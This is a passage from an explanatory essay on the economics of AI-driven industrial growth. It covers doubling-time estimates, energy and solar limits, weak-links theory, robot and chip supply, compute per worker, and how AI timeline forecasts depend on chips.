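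Factories today use methods that suit expensive workers and cheap borrowing. Binder expects an automated economy to grow considerably faster once factories switch to methods that suit cheap robots and scarce capital. His central estimate is that it would double every four to eight months (a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year).

The most certain saving comes from removing things that only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This raises growth at emergency use from 0.68 to 0.88, accounting for construction lags but not for scarcer minerals and fuel. Managers could also bring average plants closer to the best ones, which produce about 50% more from the same inputs, although Binder thinks only a third of that gap comes from methods that other plants could copy.

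Equipment could be cheaper and less durable too. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years does almost all of its work when the economy is already much larger than it was when the machine was built. Binder also assumes cheap robots can replace some machinery. Together, these changes raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41.

Older production methods might help even more. In 1947 American factories used more workers and less machinery to make a dollar of goods, so by Binder's calculation the von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since then. His model can use methods from any of five years for 97 industries whose products are comparable enough, while robots and computers always come from 2017. Combining these methods with better management, less durable equipment and the removal of what people need gives a rate of 1.69 to 1.84.

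The higher figures are much less certain. The evidence on replacing machines with workers comes from small changes in wages, but Binder applies it to labour that costs 8% as much as today. He also hasn't recalculated how quickly these methods would use up minerals and fuel.

The energy needed to build solar plants could cancel most of the gain. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that an economy with no spending on human needs could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year with today's fuels, but only 0.48 with today's solar panels. Each solar plant takes about 1.6 years to generate the electricity needed to build another, counting all the energy used by its suppliers. Solar energy production therefore can't grow faster than about 0.64 a year, and an economy that runs on it can't double in less than about 13 months. It could double every four to eight months only if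 solar plants took less energy to build.

### Faster growth with new technology

Binder proposes much lighter solar panels. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for about 25 years. His panels would be thin plastic films that robots unroll on the ground and replace after a year. The system would also include iron-air batteries to supply power at night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. He estimates that it would take 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to make its materials.

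The factories that make the panels need energy too, and rapid growth leaves less time to spread that cost over many panels. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's upper limit satisfies:

1/g = 10.4 + 154g

The 154 is the energy needed to build the factories. Solving the equation gives g = 0.054, which is a doubling time of 13 days. Construction lags raise this to 16 days. With transport delays included, the shortest doubling times for his designs range from about ten days to a month.

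This limit applies only to energy production, and approaching it would take decades of engineering. The solar cells aren't yet in large-scale production, and one of the battery's catalysts has not been shown to last more than a few hundred hours. Reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's current energy use, though seawater could supply more iodine and other cell designs might avoid caesium. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose long supply chains are harder to analyse from basic physics.

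Forethought expects growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. If robots and the machines that make them become twice as easy to build, the growth rate doubles. Forethought thinks this would happen after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. If output initially doubles every year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of output, output would rise 512-fold in a little over five years. The next doubling would then take about six weeks.

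Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* gives a related reason to expect acceleration. In standard growth models, a larger economy produces more inventions as well as more goods, so growth speeds up once labour is automated. Epoch cautions that other bottlenecks could prevent this.

Eventually the planet would run out of room or energy. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about a billion times the number built so far. Extending the experience curves that far gives doubling times of a few hours to a few days, or under a second in the most extreme case.

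But this counts only the energy that robots use to move, and mines and factories need energy too. If Binder's panels covered all the world's land, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts. People now use 18 terawatts, so if energy use grows in step with output, there is room for only about eight doublings. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, it would fall to about eight weeks by the end of those eight. It would fall to about four months if each halving took five doublings, and to a day or two if each took only one.

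A reader commenting on Forethought's note pointed out that a factory powered by solar panels can't copy itself faster than those panels can supply the energy to make new panels. By Binder's estimate, this limit rules out doubling in a day or two unless the technology is very different from anything he designed.

Forethought suggests that nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that build things from very small parts, could eventually let robots double in days or weeks. Smaller things are generally faster to build, and living things can reproduce quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought uses animals with brains as its guide because simple bacteria might not be able to go on to build complex machines.

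These comparisons show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but an automated industry would also have to make things that rats don't, such as steel and computer chips. Binder adds that even the fastest-growing algae can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or form large, stable structures. Nanotechnology might avoid those limits, but it would still need power lines to use energy far from where it was collected and batteries to use it at night. Binder can't rule out that energy production would double in several days if nanotechnology could do everything where it collected the energy. Neither he nor Forethought has a design for such machines, so there is little basis for predicting when they could be built.

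## How long would the change take, and what could hold it back?

Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, energy production would probably take four to five years to double, because today's economy makes too few of the machines and buildings needed for fast growth. The next doubling would take about half as long. Many economists expect much slower growth, mainly because they doubt machines will soon be able to do every job.

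### Rebuilding the economy for growth

The doubling times in the previous section are for an economy that already has the right mix of mines, factories and builders. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder estimates how long today's American economy would take to reach that mix. He assumes that robots and AI have replaced every worker in 71 industries, and that a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and people keep consuming exactly what they do now.

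Over a long enough period, the fastest way to make a lot of almost any product, whether electricity or shoes, is to expand the industries that help each other grow and switch to the final product late. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by going out of the way to reach a motorway.

The machinery and metals industries double within months. The United States makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires, so moving modest resources into them has a large effect. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which include electricity, take the longest. Utilities are already a large part of the economy, which leaves fewer resources elsewhere to divert to them, and power stations need a lot of capital per dollar of output. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs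 energy.

If every plant runs around the clock and new capital starts working immediately, utilities double their output in 2.4 years and reach eight times today's output in 4.9. At the hours plants run now, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. The table shows how construction lags and consumption slow the first doubling when plants run around the clock.

| Maximum share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
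|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Investing more than 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. With half of output invested and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years.

The first doubling takes longer roughly in proportion to the lag. If everything took as long to build as a fab, the average lag would be two years, and extending Binder's trend would put the first doubling at about nine years.

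Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion worth, but people are still using most of it, and houses are of little use for industrial work such as steelmaking.

The change could be faster than Binder estimates, because industry will probably have shifted towards robots and machine-building before machines can do every job. It could also be slower, because his planner always knows what each industry will need, while real companies have to guess.

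Binder also considers a simpler case, in which investors build a separate automated economy with money from the existing one. The automated economy reinvests everything it makes, and total output has doubled once it produces as much as the old economy:

years to double = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

Here g is the automated economy's yearly growth rate, k is the capital it needs per dollar of yearly output, and s is the share of the old economy's output that investors put into it each year. Suppose g is 0.6 and k is 3. If s is 13%, about the share of output that the United States now spends on physical capital, the doubling takes 4.5 years. If s is 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only eight years, because the automated economy's own growth soon adds more capital each year than investors do.

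### Weak links

Many growth economists doubt that automation would speed up growth this much, because output depends on many tasks and the ones machines can't do, which they call weak links, will hold back the rest. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Charles Jones of Stanford University points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

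How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential. Suppose machines make output of some tasks unlimited while output of the others stays the same:

increase in total output = (1 / share of tasks still limited)^(σ/(1 − σ))

If 5% of tasks are still limited, the number in brackets is 20. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is one, so output rises 20-fold. With σ at 0.25, the exponent is one-third, so output rises only 2.7-fold.

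The evidence suggests that σ is well below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite surveys in which the typical estimate for substitution between capital and labour is about 0.5, and they argue that σ for individual tasks should be no higher. They also find computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if cheap computing can't replace most other things.

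Weak links matter a lot if AI can do only cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labour accounts for about a third of the economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. But this calculation leaves out any inventions the AI might make and holds the number of people doing other work constant.

### What if freed workers take over the remaining tasks?

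People who lose their jobs to machines could do the tasks that machines can't. Forethought assumes some of this will happen, with former office workers doubling the manual workforce. If people started out doing every task and machines took over 95% of them, each remaining task could have 20 times as many workers. That would multiply the increase in output by another 20.

This exaggerates how much freed workers could add today, because machines already do many tasks. Jones and Tonetti put the share at 81% in 2023. Going from 81% to 95% would leave people with 5% of tasks instead of 19%, so each remaining task would have 3.8 times as many workers. Labour also earned 58% of income in 2023. In their framework, the increase from today's economy would then be:

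(1/0.58)^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 3.8^(1/(1 − σ))

The first factor comes from making output of the already automated tasks unlimited. The second comes from automating more tasks and moving their workers.

| σ | Workers don't move | Workers move, starting with no automation | Workers move, starting with 81% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20x | 400x | 25x |
| 0.3 | 3.6x | 72x | 8.5x |
| 0.25 | 2.7x | 54x | 7.1x |

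Freed workers therefore make a large difference even from today's starting point. If output rose 7-fold to 25-fold over 20 years, it would grow by 10–17% a year. The increase could be smaller because retraining takes time. Growth would slow again once everyone had moved, because output would then depend on how fast people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is only 0.5% a year.

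### A forecast based on past automation

Jones and Tonetti's forecast already lets workers move between tasks, and automation still speeds up growth only gradually. In their January draft, with σ at 0.5, output per person is only 4% above its previous trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060.

The simulation is based on how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. ChatGPT listed the essential tasks in several American industries, then estimated how much of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and have since taken over about 1.7% of the remaining ones each year. The simulation continues from there and includes a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas allow more automation.

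ChatGPT's estimates are the weakest part of the method, as Jones and Tonetti say in a disclaimer at the start of the January draft. In the March draft, halving the estimated rate of automation cuts the rate at which machines improve relative to people from at least 3.6% a year to at least 0.1%. The forecast is also sensitive to research productivity. In the January draft, a one-time 25% increase would raise the gain by 2040 from 4% to 22%.

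Jones and Tonetti lowered σ to 0.3 in the March draft and considered two cases. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person is 13% above trend in 2060. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income isn't a literal prediction. It means that growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer applies.)

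The speed of automation explains much of the difference between the two cases. At the historical pace, which automates 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, going from 81% to 95% of tasks automated would take 79 years. At the computer industry's pace of 4% a year, it would take 33. If AI did it in ten years, automation alone would raise labour's productivity by about 19% a year with σ at 0.3, compared with 2.4% at the historical pace.

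### Disagreement about full automation

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two groups' disagreement largely to weak links. But growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model too when they assume that machines eventually do every task, so much of the dispute is about whether and when full automation will happen.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts that robots will match a typical human worker by around 2030 and that economic growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than the difficulty of replacing people. The date for robots is the least certain part of this forecast because it assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, and the essay has little direct evidence for that.

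Once machines can do everything, standard growth theory does predict a dramatic change. In a review of that theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use this simple equation for the case where machines can replace people in any task:

output = A × machines + B × workers

A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. If A stays the same, output eventually grows exponentially, and if A keeps rising, the growth rate rises too. In both cases, workers' share of income falls towards zero.

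Land and other natural resources could slow this down. Trammell and Korinek allow for them with another equation:

long-run growth = growth in technology / resources' share of income

Less than 5% of income now goes to natural resources. If AI supplied the labour, growth would equal the rate at which technology improves divided by the resource share, so a 1% annual improvement and a 5% share would give growth of 20% a year. Today the divisor would also include labour's share, and the same improvement would give about 1.5%. Growth could be much slower than 20% if other inputs are poor substitutes for resources, because the resource share would then rise as resources became scarce.

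Industry can grow quickly even if machines can't do every task in the economy. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can do everything involved in making more machines, their number can grow rapidly even while a shortage of human labour holds back consumer services. The number of factories and power stations could double every year or two while kindergartens still needed human teachers. Total output as economists measure it might then rise slowly, so Jones and Tonetti's forecast doesn't rule out a rapid expansion of chipmaking. The most important tasks to automate for that expansion are in mining, construction and machine-building.

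Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as 30% a year, in Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*. They found it "hard to avoid" in standard models once AI can replace human labour. In these models, growth accelerates if:

share of output from things that people can make more of + returns to research > 1

People can make more machines and AI workers, but not more land. Erdil and Besiroglu put the returns to research at 0.32, so the share of inputs that people can make more of needs to exceed 0.68.

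Some critics reject even this conditional claim. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that returns to research will fall towards zero, and that growth must eventually slow if the share is even slightly below one. The second point is mathematically correct, but the slowdown could take a long time. If natural resources earn 5% of income, the share is 0.95. Without new technology, each tenfold increase in the number of machines would then cut their growth rate, before subtracting wear, by only about 11% (10^(−0.05) = 0.89). If resources mattered more, growth would slow sooner.

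None of these models estimates how likely full automation is. Neither Binder nor Trammell and Korinek give probabilities for their scenarios. Jones and Tonetti's slower case assumes that AI will follow the historical pattern, which the optimists dispute. Forecasting the date of full automation would require evidence about what AI and robots can do and how people will respond.

### Regulation

Governments could slow growth by refusing permits for mines, factories and power stations. Binder's half-year lag for the fastest factories starts when construction begins, so it leaves out any wait for a permit. Waiting for a permit ties up less money than building a factory does, and companies can apply for many permits at once, but a refusal stops the project.

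People usually reply that countries compete, and that one that allows rapid growth would soon overtake those that don't. Binder's simple model partly supports this, because in it an automated economy that starts very small can still catch up within about a decade. But that economy would have to buy its first machines. For leading-edge chips, those would include ASML's EUV machines, so a few governments could prevent a country from expanding on its own by blocking their sale.

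### Slow adoption

Companies often take years to use technology that already works. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists reasons that include the cost of checking AI's work, legal liability and fitting AI into existing systems. It assumes that AI could take over 60% of tasks and that companies would eventually use it for 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks. Under the weak-links formula, unlimited output from those tasks would less than double total output, even with σ at 0.5.

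New companies could avoid some of these costs by designing factories around robots from the start, but it would be harder to avoid having people check the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking could hold back growth even if AI did 99% of the work. With 1% of tasks limited, the formula gives a 100-fold increase at a σ of 0.5, but less than a fivefold increase at 0.25. People could check only samples or the finished product, and AI might eventually become reliable enough to check its own work. Customers may accept less human checking for concrete sooner than for chips.

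### Demand

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that people have to buy what the economy produces. It says that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, output would exceed consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's ghost cities. Investors could build too much of the wrong thing, as memory chip makers have done.

This is a better argument against reinvesting everything than against rapid growth. Even if people consume 80% of output, utilities double in under six years in Binder's model, before allowing for construction lags. Governments could also buy much of the output, especially in an arms race. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines keep improving, people are unlikely to cut their saving enough to stop growth from accelerating, because the return on saving becomes so high. That would change only if extra consumption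 lost its appeal much faster as people got richer.

### Political choice

Voters and governments might choose slower growth, especially if the dangers of AI become clear before most of the economic benefits arrive. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but that breaking a single link can do great damage. For example, an AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system long before robots could build a factory. Such an attack could lead governments to restrict AI while people still did most physical work.

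Trammell and Korinek doubt that such restraint could last forever, because rising wages will eventually make it worth building machines that can do all work, as long as such machines are possible at some price. But their model doesn't predict when this would happen, and 20 years of restrictions would make a large difference to when industrial growth sped up.

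## Could enough robots and chips be made to staff an automated industry?

If robots become able to do the work, manufacturers could probably build tens of millions of them within four or five years of a surge in demand. Whether there would be enough chips depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. With the estimate Damon Binder uses, industry could double in size many times before chips ran short. If replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, chips could run short after about three doublings, and if it takes 100 times as much, they would run short immediately.

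### What robots can do now

Binder points out that industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't see or plan, so engineers had to program every movement, at great expense. Newer systems learn from recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

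A robot that can do a task still might not do it reliably enough for a production line. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 50-step assembly without a mistake only 61% of the time (0.99^50). McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists cost, dexterity, uptime and safety around people as remaining obstacles for humanoids. Denain and Rivière (2026) judge in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Buyers have found more practical uses for four-legged robots, in inspection and security, and the cheapest cost about $1,600.

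Binder thinks the missing part is control rather than hardware. Remotely operated machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have since performed surgery, so machines can do skilled work when a person controls them. He expects AI that can do every remote job to be able to control these machines. That is plausible, but people used remote control only where nobody could be present, so these examples are little evidence of whether robots could match a factory worker's speed.

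### How many robots companies make

Denain and Rivière estimate output in 2025 as follows.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Companies' targets are much higher than current output. Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. The 2026 target is three times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025. Hyundai plans to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year, according to Live in the Future's *Every Humanoid Robot Maker Announced a Factory. Nobody Announced Enough Actuators*. Factory capacity is also a poor guide to sales.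 Agility Robotics says its plant could build over 10,000 humanoids a year, but it expected to ship only "hundreds" in 2025.

### From thousands to millions

Denain and Rivière also estimate how fast robot output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. They start with past surges in demand. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once it had, a ratio of 2.2. In the most comparable cases, this ratio was between 1.4 and 2.2. Applying that range to mature types of robot gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months. Robotic arms could take longer because their output now grows only about 9% a year, so a ratio of 1.4 would mean doubling every 20 months.

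Reducers would be the first humanoid parts to run short. These gears turn a motor's fast but weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and each humanoid needs 20 to 40. The world's output of two types of reducer would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. But reducers need precision in micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chipmaking, and factories can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

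Production of other parts would have to grow too. Current output of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, so makers would need 4 to 12 times as many. Public data on these parts is scarce, though, and may understate output. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot. The same supply of reducers would then be enough for only 1.7 to 5 million humanoids. But many jobs may not need such hands. Binder notes that amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks.

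Assembly looks easier. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers. The fastest builders in China could finish such a factory in 6 to 9 months, while a new one in the West usually takes two years or more. Converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. China also makes a large share of several humanoid parts, because many resemble electric vehicle parts, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*.

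Denain and Rivière consider it plausible that production will reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. They regard 1.5 to 3 million a year as clearly achievable.

In Binder's model, the transition requires about 20 million robots by the fourth year. If humanoid output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years, then doubled in the fourth, companies would build 12 to 22 million over the four years. The real total would probably be lower, because companies would spend much of the first year building factories. But Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build more robots, and an automated industry would also use robot arms and self-driving excavators. A robot that works around the clock works the hours of more than four people, so 20 million could replace nearly 90 million workers.

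### How much computing does a worker take?

The figure Binder uses for matching a human brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second or 1 PFLOP/s, comes from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one takes an average of 0.23 PFLOP/s. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server with eight processors delivers about 30 PFLOP/s:

workers replaced per server = 30 / 0.23 = 130

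A workforce of 100 million would therefore need 770,000 servers, with about 6 million processors. That is equivalent to nearly 12 million H100s, because Binder's figure works out at 3.75 PFLOP/s per processor, while an H100 does only about 2 PFLOP/s at 8 bits unless it can skip zeros.

The table shows what it would take to replace 100 million workers. For comparison, Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped the equivalent of 4.5 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 18 million a year, based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*.

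| Computing per worker | Processors in Binder's servers | H100 equivalents | Output needed, at the late-2025 rate | Electricity | Data-centre cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's estimate | 6 million | 12 million | 8 months | 9 GW | $3,300 |
| 10 times as much | 60 million | 115 million | 6 years | 90 GW | $33,000 |
| 100 times as much | 600 million | 1.15 billion | 64 years | 920 GW | $330,000 |

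Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If the range is centred on his estimate, the bottom row is about as likely as a requirement 100 times lower than that estimate. In the bottom row, computing would cost more than five years of wages at Binder's rate of $30 an hour. Few owners would pay that when money invested in other machines could double in a year or two.

Evidence from current AI fits Carlsmith's estimate well. Milkweed calculates in *Compute as People* that an H100 does about as much work in half an hour as a human expert does in an hour. An H100 runs at 2 PFLOP/s, so this is equivalent to 1 PFLOP/s for the full hour. But the comparison covers only tasks that AI models can already do, and harder tasks may take far more computation.

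Estimates of how many AI workers existing chips could run vary widely. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions, on a narrow set of tasks. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world. If running them took all 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, each worker would need about 20 times as much computing as Binder assumes. However, one of 01.me's methods starts from AI companies' revenue, so it measures what customers pay for as well as what the chips could do.

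Binder also assumes that every processor runs at its peak speed all year. Processors often wait for data from memory, and if they averaged a third of their peak speed, the number needed would triple. A figure between the first two rows of the table therefore seems a more realistic starting point than the first row, unless AI software becomes more efficient.

### Can spending overcome long lead times?

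A commenter on the first part of Binder's series found it plausible that leading-edge chips would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. The commenter still expected industry as a whole to grow quickly, but questioned whether any amount of spending could rapidly expand chipmaking, given its complexity and long lead times. They suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first.

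Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost much more than he assumes. In his model, data centres account for 0.5% of output and robot-making for 1.4%. He also argued that the industry could make up for long lead times by producing more. If a fab takes two years to build and demand doubles every year, companies would have to start building four times the capacity they need today. An economy that spends so little of its output on chips could afford to do that.

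But the supply of an input can be hard to expand even when it is a small share of cost. EUV machines account for only a tiny part of the cost of AI computing, and more money buys more of them only if ASML and its suppliers can expand. To double EUV capacity in a year without better machines, ASML would have to deliver as many machines as chipmakers already own. By Dylan Patel's figures, that is about four times what ASML can make this year, and doubling capacity in 2030 would take about seven times that year's output.

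In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel explains why ASML can't quickly expand production of its lithography machines. The light source comes from San Diego, the part that holds the mask from Connecticut, and the optics and the part that holds the wafer from Europe. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions at accelerations of nine g, and most of these movements have to be accurate to less than a nanometre. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute to the machine. But Patel also says that these companies haven't tried to expand on a massive scale, because they don't expect that much demand. With enough orders, they may be able to grow faster than they have in the past.

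The answer also depends on how much of the work machines have taken over. Negele and colleagues expect a shortage of skilled people to limit chip output, but Binder assumes full automation, which would let machines do the specialists' work. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the fab engineer forecasts growth of at most 18.2% a year in advanced chips, but the forecast covers only the next two to three years. The commenter's worry is strongest in that period, and Binder's answer becomes more convincing once robots can build lithography machines and the factories that make their parts.

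### What a single chip industry leaves out

Binder acknowledged that he might have missed a chip bottleneck because it was "hidden within a larger sector". His input-output tables have only one entry for semiconductors. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) describes the chip business as an overlapping mix of equipment suppliers, designers, manufacturers and users, which a single entry can't represent well.

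The model treats a dollar of simple control chips as interchangeable with a dollar of AI processors. In the model, adding cheap factories that can't make AI processors could therefore increase AI computing capacity. The model also groups ASML with makers of ordinary machinery, so it allows the supply of EUV machines to grow as fast as the supply of lathes.

This could matter a lot, because every essential industry has to grow at the same rate on a steady growth path. If leading-edge chip output could grow only 30% a year, automated industry would eventually slow to 30% too, unless it used fewer of these chips per unit of output. Binder could test this by giving leading-edge chips, HBM and lithography machines their own entries, each with its own construction lag.

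### Could older chips do the work?

Another commenter asked Binder whether he was distinguishing leading-edge chips from the rest, since EUV might be hard to expand while production on older nodes could grow quickly. Chinese firms now make 7-nanometre chips without EUV. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does 16-bit arithmetic at somewhat less than a third of the speed of each die of the newer B200.

Patel says the practical difference is larger, because big models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip, but at only about one terabyte per second between chips and a tenth of that between racks. He estimates that Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as the previous generation on two large Chinese models, each generating 100 tokens a second, although its arithmetic is only two to three times as fast.

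That comparison also supports using older nodes. Both generations come from the same manufacturing process, so the 20-fold gain must come from better design and faster links, and designers could copy some of those improvements in a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel agrees that some would transfer, and he thinks companies might turn to older nodes if they needed computing power badly enough.

Older processors would still need HBM, which is already scarce, because ordinary memory is much slower. One of Rubin's HBM stacks supplies 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary memory connected along the same length of chip edge supplies at most about 128 gigabytes per second. Older processors would also use more electricity. The A100 uses 1.8 times as much per operation as the H100, and at that ratio the 90 gigawatts in the middle row of the table would rise to about 165. Older nodes could therefore add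 useful capacity in an emergency, but they couldn't fully replace new ones.

### When chips would run short

A simple projection shows when demand for computing would overtake supply. Suppose full automation arrives at the end of 2028, and sales of AI chips grow 2.5-fold a year until then, as they have recently, reaching the equivalent of about 280 million H100s a year. Suppose sales then grow 50% a year, because chipmakers have few wafers left to take from phones and computers. Suppose also that industry starts with the equivalent of 100 million workers, and that its need for computing grows as fast as its output.

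| Computing per worker | Chips run short if industry doubles every year | Chips run short if industry doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's estimate | after 11 years | after more than 60 years |
| 10 times as much | after 3 years | after 25 years |
| 100 times as much | immediately | immediately |

In the middle row, annual doubling would use up the supply after about three doublings, close to the commenter's guess of four. This assumes all new AI chips go to automated industry. If other users kept half of them, the shortage would begin after eight months instead of three years. In the right-hand column, the 25 years would shrink to seven if chip sales grew 30% a year instead of 50%.

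The first doubling of energy production would probably take four to five years, which would give chipmakers more time than either column suggests. More efficient software could help even more. If software halved the computing per worker every two years, an industry that doubled annually would need only 41% more chips each year, so supply growing at 50% would keep up indefinitely in the first two rows of the table. Binder acknowledges that growth could slow considerably if AI workers need 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes, but he expects falling costs to solve the problem fairly soon.

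## How much do AI timelines depend on chips?

A forecast for 2040 depends on chips much more than a forecast for 2030 does. Higher spending and better software account for about three-quarters of the recent growth in what developers can train, and cheaper computing for only about an eighth. The share from cheaper computing will rise when spending can no longer grow so fast, probably around the end of this decade.

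Many timeline models start by estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI with some ability, such as doing all of a programmer's work. They then ask when a developer could afford it:

training compute = hardware in use (in dollars) × computing per dollar × length of the training run

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. Software efficiency matters because a better training method can get the same result from fewer operations.

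| Input | Growth a year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in use | 2.5x | a third |
| Computing per dollar | 1.4x | an eighth |
| Length of run | 1.4x | an eighth |
| Software efficiency | 3x | two-fifths |

The first three rows multiply to about 5, the yearly growth in training compute since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives the 1.4 for computing per dollar. That is growth of about 40% a year, slightly below the 49% that Epoch AI has measured in chip sales since 2023. The figure for run length comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and dividing 3.5 by that figure gives the 2.5 for hardware.

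The software estimate is the least certain in the table. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

A simple example shows how much better chips matter while everything else keeps growing. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes:

ln 1,000 / ln 5 = 4.3 years

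Without the 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar, it takes:

ln 1,000 / ln (5/1.4) = 5.4 years

Losing all progress in price-performance would therefore delay a 1,000-fold increase in training compute by about 13 months. But the example ignores whether anyone could pay for it. If a run costs $1 billion today, one with 1,000 times the compute would cost over $200 billion with that progress and $1 trillion without it. If budgets and run lengths stopped growing, compute could grow only as computing got cheaper, and the same 1,000-fold increase would take 20 years.

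### Cotra's forecast from 2020

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report. Cotra made several guesses at the computation needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. One guess started from how much computing the human brain does. She weighted the guesses, projected when a developer could afford that much computation, and got a median date of about 2050.

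*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* says that Cotra assumed the price of computing would halve roughly every 2.5 years, and calls this too optimistic. But her assumption has held up well. It implies that computing per dollar grows 32% a year, very close to the 30% that now looks like a defensible forecast.

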